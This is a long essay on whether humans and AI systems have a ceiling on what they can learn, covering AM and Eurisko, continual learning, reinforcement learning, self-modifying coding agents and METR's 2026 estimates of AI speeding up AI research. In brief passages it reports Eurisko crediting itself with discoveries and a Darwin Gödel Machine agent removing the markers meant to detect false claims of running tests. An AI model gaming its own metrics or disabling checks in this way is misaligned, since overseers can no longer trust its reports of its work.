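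Other physicists dispute the paper. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) writes that it "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". The paper starts from the classical theory and converts its variables into quantum ones, an approach that stalled in the 1980s. Oppenheim finds that the paper avoids some of the problems from that period and assumes away or ignores the rest. A formal reply, *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (2026), appeared before the end of the month. Even if the theory were correct, it would not have passed Altman's test without evidence that Astra had its own reasons for choosing the problem.

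The year's results in mathematics are a harder case for Deutsch, because the proofs are correct. In November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about prime numbers, after about six weeks of work with Anthropic's model Claude. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released in October. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to find. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, reported that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code".

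A system that only rearranged known proofs would be unlikely to come up with such a code. Deutsch could answer that novelty is not enough, since evolution produced the wings of pterodactyls without explaining them. On his view, the system must also be able to explain why its proof works. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, so she asked Astra to state what one part of the construction guarantees. Astra put together reasonable statements from claims scattered across the paper. This is only one answer about one part, but a person who understood the proof would give the same kind of answer. A stricter test would be to change an assumption in the problem and ask the model which steps still hold.

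People chose the problems in these cases, or at least set the agenda, so the models have no story of the kind Deutsch asks for. That may count against calling them persons, but it counts less against calling them universal learners, because a student whose teacher picked every problem could still learn without a fixed ceiling.

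## Science as a learner that outlives its members

The argument Hall found most compelling is about many minds working in succession, whereas Deutsch and Hassabis make claims about what one mind could learn. Memory and lifespan limit what each scientist can learn, but students build on what their teachers published, and Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. Anyone who could build one machine with human-level intelligence could run many copies of it as a scientific community. Human-level ability would therefore be enough for universal learning, even if no single human is a universal learner.

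Hall points out that science has already moved far beyond anything our ancestors needed. People are born with a sense of up, down and solid ground, and they had to override it to accept that they live on a spinning planet. He concludes that people can both extend their inborn ways of learning and surpass them.

This shows that science has passed some limits, but it doesn't rule out limits ahead. A community that would reach its ceiling in another thousand years would have much the same history so far. Adding members does not by itself remove a ceiling. If no chimpanzee could ever grasp why the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, a million immortal chimpanzees would not grasp it. A community helps if its members lack time, memory or variety, or if a group can know things that none of its members could learn.

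### A proof in 500 papers

One candidate for such knowledge is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. Simple groups do not break down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers do not factor into smaller numbers. Under the classification, every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, contains about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> operations.

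About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in some 500 papers totaling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete. But one case depended on an unfinished manuscript, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not close the gap until 2004, with about 1,200 more pages. For some 20 years, many mathematicians had believed that they had collectively proved the theorem when they had not. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a shorter proof before the people who understood the original died. Gorenstein died in 1992, and the others continued the work.

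Few people, if any, have checked every page, so mathematicians who use the theorem rely on their colleagues. Yet each page had an author who understood it, and a trained mathematician can study any of them. At five pages a day, reading all 10,000 would take five and a half years. The community overcame a limit on speed, but it did not prove anything that was beyond its members' understanding.

A stronger case would be a theory that worked only when a thousand people each applied one part of it, with none of them able to grasp the whole. The group could still use it to solve new problems. If learning is judged by what a learner can do with a subject, as with the four-dimensional mazes, the group would have learned the theory even though none of its members had.

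### Trying many biases at once

Hall also uses the community to answer the argument from inductive bias. Individuals often have the wrong bias, and he suspects that even someone with unlimited memory and lifespan might become too set in their ways to change it. A community can try many biases and keep those that fit some part of the world. His example of a maverick is Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that continents drift. Most geologists rejected the idea. Wegener died in 1930, and geologists did not accept continental movement until the 1960s, after studies of the sea floor.

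A simple model shows how efficient this search can be. Suppose that 1,024 scientists each have a different bias, and that one of them always predicts correctly. The community adopts the majority's prediction and, after each result, ignores everyone who was wrong from then on. Each time the majority is wrong, this removes at least half of the remaining scientists, so the community makes at most ten mistakes. A million scientists would make at most 20. This limit no longer holds if none of them has the right bias. Putnam's recipe also applies to a community of programs, because together they form a single program, so there is some computable sequence that the whole community would mispredict.

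Real communities also drop people for reasons other than wrong predictions, as Wegener's case shows. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new.

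The same survey is relevant to Hall's step from one machine to a community. If all 1,024 scientists in the model were copies with the same bias, they would be no better than one. Evans found that models without step-by-step reasoning produced a narrow range of similar ideas. Reasoning models ranged more widely, but none spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that a supposed effect does not exist, whereas people did so more freely. A community of machines therefore needs variety as well as numbers. Engineers could provide it by training machines on different data or giving them different goals, so the lack of variety is not a permanent obstacle.

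### Climbing to the frontier

Members of a community that lasts for centuries still have to learn what earlier members found. Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* that this gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by specialising, but specialists then have to work in teams. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor, but he and his colleague Stan Mazor needed Federico Faggin to turn the design into a working chip.

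Jones tested this with US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone became about 6 percent less likely per decade to change fields between patents. Drug patents had more than twice as many inventors as patents on amusement devices, yet the average age at first patent was about 29 in nearly every field. Jones argues that people avoid fields that demand much more study for the same income, so inventors in fields with more to learn specialise more narrowly instead.

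Because people die, a limit on how fast they learn could become a ceiling on what their community can learn. If the average age at which people reach the frontier of knowledge kept rising at the same rate for 800 years, it would pass 80, and most people would die before getting there. Specialisation postpones the problem, unless a discovery requires one person to master several fields.

But the burden can also fall. Jones notes that a scientific revolution might simplify what people have to learn, and that better teaching might pass it on faster. Deutsch went further in *The Fabric of Reality*, arguing that knowledge grows in depth as well as breadth, as general theories replace many separate ones, and that depth is growing slightly faster. A student who learns Newton's laws does not need separate rules for falling stones and planets. Jones's patent data suggest that breadth was growing faster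 in technology, at least over those 25 years, though Deutsch's claim is about understanding the main theories, not about inventing things.

### What steady progress costs

Economists have also measured how much research it takes to keep up a constant rate of growth. Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found declines almost everywhere they looked:

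| Area | Average yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% |
| Crop yields | about 5% |
| US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |
| Individual firms | about 10% |

For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold while growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

These figures depend on measuring progress as percentage growth. Suppose ten researchers each add one unit a year to an output of 100, which is growth of 10 percent. Once output reaches 1,000, the same ten units are growth of only 1 percent. By this measure the researchers are a tenth as productive, although each adds as much as before. Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

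Discoveries can require more and more work without there being a ceiling. Suppose the first discovery takes one year of a researcher's work, the second takes two, and so on. A hundred discoveries take 5,050 years of work and a thousand take 500,500, but no discovery is out of reach. That remains true even if each one takes twice as long as the one before, though the hundredth would then need about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> years of work.

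In practice, a community cannot keep adding people forever. US research effort has grown by 4.3 percent a year. If the world had 10 million researchers today and their number grew at that rate, in about 160 years there would be as many researchers as there are people alive now, about 8 billion. To keep up the pace after that, science would need better methods or machines that do research.

Better institutions might also help. The forum post *against the burden of knowledge* compares science to a car that burns more and more fuel without going faster. The car may be climbing a hill, but its engine may also be wearing out. If funders and universities waste much of the extra money, the figures partly measure that waste.

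### Counting disruptive papers

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) measures how often new work displaces old work. Its CD index is an average score across all later papers that cite a given paper or the earlier work it refers to. A later paper scores 1 if it cites only the given paper, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the earlier work. If seven later papers cite only the given paper, one cites both and two cite only the earlier work, the index is (7 − 1) ÷ 10, or 0.6. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62 after five years.

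Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. But the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed nearly constant. The average fell largely because scientists published far more papers that were not highly disruptive.

Holst and colleagues objected in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that many of the highest scores came from faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later papers as citing that paper's sources, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Suppose 30 percent of old papers and 5 percent of new ones have this fault, and all others score 0. The average would fall from 0.30 to 0.05 without any change in science. They found that most of the papers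 listed without references did have them, and that correcting for the fault eliminated the decline for papers and reduced it for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that a significant decline remains even in their critics' dataset, with the critics' own measure and without the papers that list no references. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some of these don't use citation data, such as an analysis of the wording of US patents. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the list's five authors, so it is not independent, but it includes exceptions, such as AI research, which became more disruptive after 2014. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980.

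The average probably fell, though by less than first estimated. For the universality hypothesis, the number of disruptive papers matters more than the average. If science were close to a ceiling, that number should fall towards zero, and so far it has not.

### Thinking forever on a finite supply of energy

Even a community with no other limits needs energy and somewhere to store what it learns. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that such a community could keep thinking forever on a finite supply of energy. A colder thinking machine works more slowly but uses less energy for each thought. As the universe expanded and cooled, the community could cool with it, and hibernate for longer and longer periods to get rid of waste heat. If the first thought used one unit of energy and each later thought used half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed two units.

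Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman challenged this in 2000, after astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If a constant dark energy drives the expansion, distant galaxies will move permanently out of reach, leaving any community with only a finite amount of matter and energy. Space would also keep a minimum temperature, roughly 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees above absolute zero. This would set a minimum on the energy each thought needs, so a finite supply of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts. In 2004 Krauss and Starkman estimated that no civilisation could ever process more than about 10<sup>120</sup> bits.

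In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch answers that nobody knows what dark energy is, and that people might learn to use it as an energy source. They would have to collect it over ever greater distances, so their thinking would slow down. But if they ran as computer programs, they would not notice the slowdown, and the total number of steps in their thinking would have no limit.

This is only a possibility. Nobody knows how to extract energy from constant dark energy, so Deutsch needs dark energy to be something else. In 2025 the DESI galaxy survey found hints that dark energy is weakening, which would undermine Krauss and Starkman's assumption but would not supply any energy. Deutsch also holds that people can achieve whatever the laws of nature do not forbid. If those laws forbid endless thought, he would have to accept that learning ends.

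In that case, no physical learner could go on learning forever, and Hall's claim about science in the long run would be false if taken literally. But the limit would apply equally to humans, machines and aliens. Like a human lifespan, it would restrict how much anyone could learn in total without ruling out any subject that fits within that amount. Humans might still be able to learn whatever other learners can.

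### Talk at the frontier

Hall assumes that many copies of a human-level machine would make a scientific community. The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent 45 years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, thinks a community needs more than that. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026), he argued that human intelligence belongs to groups rather than brains. He reasoned that nobody spoke English before there was a group of English speakers, and that people absorb a group's knowledge by living in it.

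Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where people have already agreed on the data or the rules. His examples include chess, mathematical problems and protein folding. In the 1980s, researchers claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but people had given it data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to trust. Collins argues that scientists at the frontier have to settle what counts as a result, and that they need new language for problems nobody foresaw.

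*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example from the early days of a type of gas laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams put a heavy component on the bench, and their lasers failed because the wire to it was too long. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the component upside down above the laser, with a short wire, often without knowing why this mattered. A system that learned only from published papers would not have learned to mount the component this way.

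Collins and Thorne also tested 20 language models in April 2025 with a variation on a well-known puzzle. In the original, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks a box, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the last box doubles the chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players had survived an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching, while the ten people whose replies were counted all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Collins and Thorne left out four human replies, including a bare "yes". The models of late 2026 are also much stronger. Collins and Thorne expected models to solve the puzzle once people had discussed it in writing, so only unpublished puzzles would now test their view.

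A community of AI systems could meet some of Collins's conditions. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of language models play a game in which random pairs earned points for choosing the same name. Whole groups settled on a shared name without central instruction. The groups also developed preferences that the models did not show individually. But the models chose from a fixed list, so they did not have to invent a name or discover that they needed one.

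A harder test would be to give a group of AI systems a laboratory, let them train newcomers and remember their conversations, and see whether they developed a concept that human scientists later found useful. Collins and Thorne accept that a language model could join a group of experts and learn from their talk, though they think it would first need a structured apprenticeship in the wider subject. Their claim is therefore that AI lacks the necessary training and access, which is weaker than claiming that AI can never do frontier science.

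If Collins is right, Hall's argument would also have to change what it says about humans. A person who grew up outside any group would have no language and could not do science, however long they lived. The universal learner, if there is one, would be a society. A thousand copies of a machine would become a society only after working and talking together for some time.

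## Programs built to improve themselves, from Eurisko to 2026

Researchers tried to build self-improving machines long before anyone could run a thousand copies of one. John McCarthy and his co-authors listed self-improvement among seven topics in their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI became a research field. Of the attempts to build such machines, sceptics most often cite AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University. Hall finds this ironic because these two programs came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted.

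### A program that looked for interesting mathematics

AM, a program from 1976, explored elementary mathematics. It started with about 115 concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth trying. It defined new concepts, gathered data about them and conjectured connections between them (Lenat, 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*). AM kept a list of tasks, each with a score. It repeatedly took the highest-scoring task and applied the heuristics that suited it, which could create new concepts and add further tasks.

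Each concept was a short program in the language Lisp, and AM made new concepts by changing the code. For example, a test for whether two lists are identical can check that their first items match, then apply the same test to the rest of each list. When AM deleted the check on the first items, the remaining test was true of any two lists of the same length, which led AM to the concept of number.

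From there AM reached addition, multiplication and divisors. A heuristic for examining extreme cases led it to the primes, the numbers above 1 with the fewest divisors. AM conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had known both statements for centuries, and AM had no way to prove either. After that it found little of interest.

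In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute both AM's success and its stall to the way it stored concepts. Lisp is closely tied to mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp definition often produces another sensible mathematical concept. As AM moved away from its starting point, the definitions grew longer and small changes stopped producing useful concepts. If one change in ten is good and the next useful concept needs four good changes at once, only one attempt in 10,000 will find it. AM also had no heuristics for the new fields it had opened up and could not invent any.

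Nobody tested this explanation properly. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure of AI", despite its novel behaviour, because no one ran follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase recalls that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

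### Rules that change rules

Lenat designed Eurisko to invent heuristics as well as concepts. He explains in *EURISKO* that he first expected to add heuristics to AM as one more field to explore. But each heuristic was a large block of Lisp code, and changing it at random almost always produced a useless rule. He therefore created a language that divides each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, such as the conditions for using it, the actions it recommends and its worth. Changing one slot usually produced a different rule that still made sense.

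Eurisko ran three nested loops, which chose a topic, a task within that topic, and a heuristic for the task. Lenat stored these loops in the same form as the rest of the program's knowledge so that Eurisko could rewrite them too. Whenever it did, it introduced a bug, which Lenat attributed partly to the program's limited knowledge of programming.

Eurisko worked in eight areas, including number theory, three-dimensional computer chips and fleet design for a war game called Traveller. According to the journalist George Johnson, it easily won the 1981 Traveller tournament with some help from Lenat, who had never played the game by hand. Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit and the program 40 percent, and thought that neither could have won alone. In one run, Eurisko created a separate task list for Traveller, ran out of things to try, and days later merged what was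 left into its general list for games.

Eurisko also showed how self-improvement can go wrong. One of its new rules soon had almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that the rule only looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised the program's measure of its own progress without improving its ability.

### How the failures became a fallacy

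Hall divides the early learning programs into those that learned from experience, but only within an area their designers had chosen, and those that had a wider range but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Researchers also worked for 25 years on programs that write programs, the most obvious way for a machine to extend itself, and then largely gave up. The exception was genetic programming, which breeds programs by combining and altering them, but Hall thinks it hit the same ceiling as AM. Sceptics concluded that any machine would stall this way, and called the opposite belief the bootstrap fallacy.

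AM stalled for lack of new heuristics. Eurisko could make heuristics, but it stalled on tasks that needed new kinds of slot or better control code, which Lenat had to supply. Each repair exposed another obstacle, and a person made every repair. This is good evidence that programs of this kind depended on their designers, but it isn't evidence that no program could ever make the repairs itself. All of these programs also ran on computers far weaker than a modern phone.

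The theorems about computable learners do not fill the gap, since they set no level at which every program must stop improving.

### Von Neumann's constructor

Hall answers the sceptics with two analogies. One comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Factories suggest that it can't, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. Von Neumann's design combines three machines:

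1. A constructor builds any machine from a written description.
2. A copier duplicates any description.
3. A controller tells the constructor to build the machine described, tells the copier to duplicate the description, and attaches the duplicate to the new machine.

If the description is of these three machines themselves, they will build another set of three and give it a copy of the description. They use the description twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy, so it does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Living cells use DNA in both ways, although von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

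The text can also describe a fourth machine, which the offspring then carry as extra equipment. If someone alters that part of the text, the offspring get different equipment and can still reproduce. Complexity can therefore increase from one generation to the next, and no general law limits a machine to making things simpler than itself.

The analogy doesn't give Hall the source of good concepts that the "concept constructor" he imagines in the mind would need, though. Von Neumann's constructor can build anything from a description, just as a computer can run any program, but neither works out what the description or program should be.

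### Why evolution did not stop at single cells

Hall's other analogy is evolution, which does have such a source in random variation and natural selection. He argues that evolution faces the same problem as AM. Each new structure increases the number of possible changes, so the search should have stalled at single cells. Since it didn't, he concludes that some technique must keep narrowing the search as organisms become more complex, and that programmers might be able to copy it.

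Biologists have found part of that technique. In 1995, Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on a gene called *eyeless* in parts of fruit flies where it is normally inactive, and the flies grew extra eyes on their legs, wings and antennae. The mouse version of the gene also produced extra eyes, and these were still fly eyes. The gene switches on many others, so a small genetic change can make a whole organ grow in a new place. Lenat likewise designed his slots so that small changes would produce variants that work.

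Rising complexity might need less explanation than Hall thinks. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that life began near the lowest possible complexity and had little room to become simpler, so even aimless change would make some organisms more complex over time. But his argument doesn't explain why evolution kept producing organs as useful as eyes.

A laboratory experiment offers more direct evidence about ceilings. Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria growing in the same conditions since 1988. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the bacteria's fitness over the first 20,000 generations. One curve levels off at a maximum, while the other keeps rising more and more slowly, with no maximum. The second curve better predicted fitness over the next 30,000 generations.

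Evolution therefore shows that a search without a designer can keep finding improvements for billions of years. But it searches with enormous populations, and no individual organism gets better at evolving. It is also very slow. For more than a billion years, every living thing was a single cell, and an observer would have thought evolution had stalled, much as AM did after it reached the primes. Hall himself says that the argument from evolution does not directly show that humans are universal learners.

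### Models that stop learning when they are released

A modern language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve its output. Developers usually stop adjusting them when they release the model. Millions of people use the same weights, and developers would have to repeat their safety tests if those weights kept changing. Users could also deliberately teach the model bad habits. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day. Training a network on new material also tends to overwrite what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

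A released model can still use new information in a conversation and save notes to read later, like a person who forms no new long-term memories but keeps a careful diary. These notes can hold facts and instructions, but they are a poor substitute for practice.

A network could lose the ability to learn even if developers kept training it. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then gave it another pair, and another, for thousands of pairs. In an earlier report of the work, accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early pair to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler network achieves. Each score was for the pair the network had just been trained on, so the drop was not due to forgetting. Many of the network's units had stopped responding to anything, and others duplicated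 one another.

This learner got worse as training continued because of the standard training method, so its apparent ceiling did not apply to neural networks in general. Dohare and colleagues removed it with a small change to that method, continually resetting a few of the least useful units to random values. Networks trained this way kept learning for as long as the experiments ran.

Later work has dealt mostly with forgetting. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught language models new facts and measured how much worse the models did on older questions. Ordinary training cut the score by 89 percent. A method that changed only the few memory slots most relevant to each new fact cut it by 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts equally well. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported that a model could learn several skills one after another with little forgetting if its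 teacher was a copy of itself that had been given worked examples.

Models can also write their own training material. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write study notes about it and train on the notes. They then rewarded it for notes that helped it answer questions without the passage. Its score without the passage rose from 33 to 47 percent, slightly higher than with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But as the model worked through more passages, it forgot earlier ones. These methods reduce particular obstacles to lifelong learning, but the experiments cover only a few skills or some thousands of facts, far less than a person learns in a working life.

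### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers also improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If reinforcement learning could only bring out abilities the model already had, the earlier training would set a ceiling on what the model could do.

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning, as researchers then practised it, did little more than that. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. Models with reinforcement learning did better when they had one attempt, but the base models they came from caught up and overtook them when both had hundreds. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

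| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average score with one attempt | 16% | 47.5% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | over 99% | 50% |

Training has made the model more reliable on A and has removed the rare successes on B.

Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia replied a month later that such studies had stopped training too early. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the base model never solved, however many attempts it was given. It improved most where the base model had been weakest. Later in 2025, Yiyou Sun and colleagues found tasks on which a model earned almost no reward for a long time and then quickly became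 nearly perfect, much like the maze player who was stuck for over a hundred mazes.

However, Fang Wu and colleagues studied models including the Nvidia one and found that the models usually lost access to more correct solutions than they gained. So longer training can add abilities, but it doesn't always widen the total range.

The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. A language model gives almost every piece of text some probability, so the base model could in principle produce any solution by luck. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, its chance of getting the whole proof right is less than 1 in 10<sup>45</sup>. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99.9 percent, that chance becomes 37 percent. No one could have seen the proof without the training, even if the training is described as bringing out an ability that was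 already there. Reinforcement learning helped to produce the models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, so any ceiling the base models impose is not low.

### An agent that edits its own code

In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes part of its own design, whereas reinforcement learning leaves the design of the system to people. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

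The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent from the archive, favouring high scores and agents with few descendants.
2. Have a model study a record of that agent's failures and propose a change.
3. Have the agent make the change to its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming problems, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

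Keeping the whole archive matters because a change that lowers the score now may lead to a better agent later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems in a test based on real open-source software, up from 20 percent. On another test, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes included viewing part of a file instead of all of it, making several attempts and choosing the best, and keeping notes on what had already failed. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive scored lower in the end.

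The final agent performed about as well as the best open-source agents that people had designed for the same test. The run stopped for practical reasons, after two weeks and about $22,000, so the scores do not show where the system would have levelled off. But the language model's weights never changed, and the agents could not edit the procedure for choosing parents. Better tools can improve a model's results, but they can't give it a skill that it lacks and cannot work out from its notes.

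The system also repeated Eurisko's problem with false credit. Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims. Later that year, Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Selecting agents for programming skill may therefore fail to select for skill at self-improvement.

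Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, then tests the results and builds on the best. One of its discoveries sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve therefore improved the training of the models it uses, but the gain was small, and nearly all of the improvement still came from people.

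### METR's measurements of 2026

By late 2026 the loop had become much stronger. The nonprofit METR tests AI models and tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first records how long skilled people take to do each task, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

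Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR had already warned in May that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and that the November update, which adds much longer tasks, shows some abilities still improving exponentially. Models did less well where success depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

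The speed of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that multiplying the horizon by the same factor is not equally hard at every length. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

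Ordinary work also differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear rules for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

METR also studied whether AI was speeding up its own development. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of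 benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the omissions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that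 Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the evidence most relevant to whether this improvement will level off.

Doubling the rate of progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose better algorithms and more computing power each contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power grows no faster, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each, tripling the output with the same computing power requires nine times the labour.

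Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. As in other sciences, ideas get harder to find, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Progress will speed up further only if each improvement adds more research ability than the next one requires, which is similar to the condition for Turing's atomic pile.

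Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

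### Curves with and without a ceiling

Hall ends his case for universality by observing that science and technology have improved themselves along an exponential trend. METR's figures don't necessarily extend that argument to machines, because growth that will stop at a ceiling can look exponential for a long time. A logistic curve, for example, grows by a nearly constant percentage while it is far below its ceiling and slows as it gets close.

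Suppose that three systems start with a time horizon of one hour. The first doubles it in every period forever. The other two follow logistic curves that start at almost the same rate:

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 1,000,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 hours | 31 hours | 32 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 506 hours | 1,023 hours |
| 15 | 32,768 hours | 970 hours | 31,728 hours |

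After five periods, the systems differ by about 3 percent, far less than the measurement error. METR makes the same point in explaining why it does not fit logistic curves to its data. It says small differences in the early data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes" (the levels where the curves flatten out).

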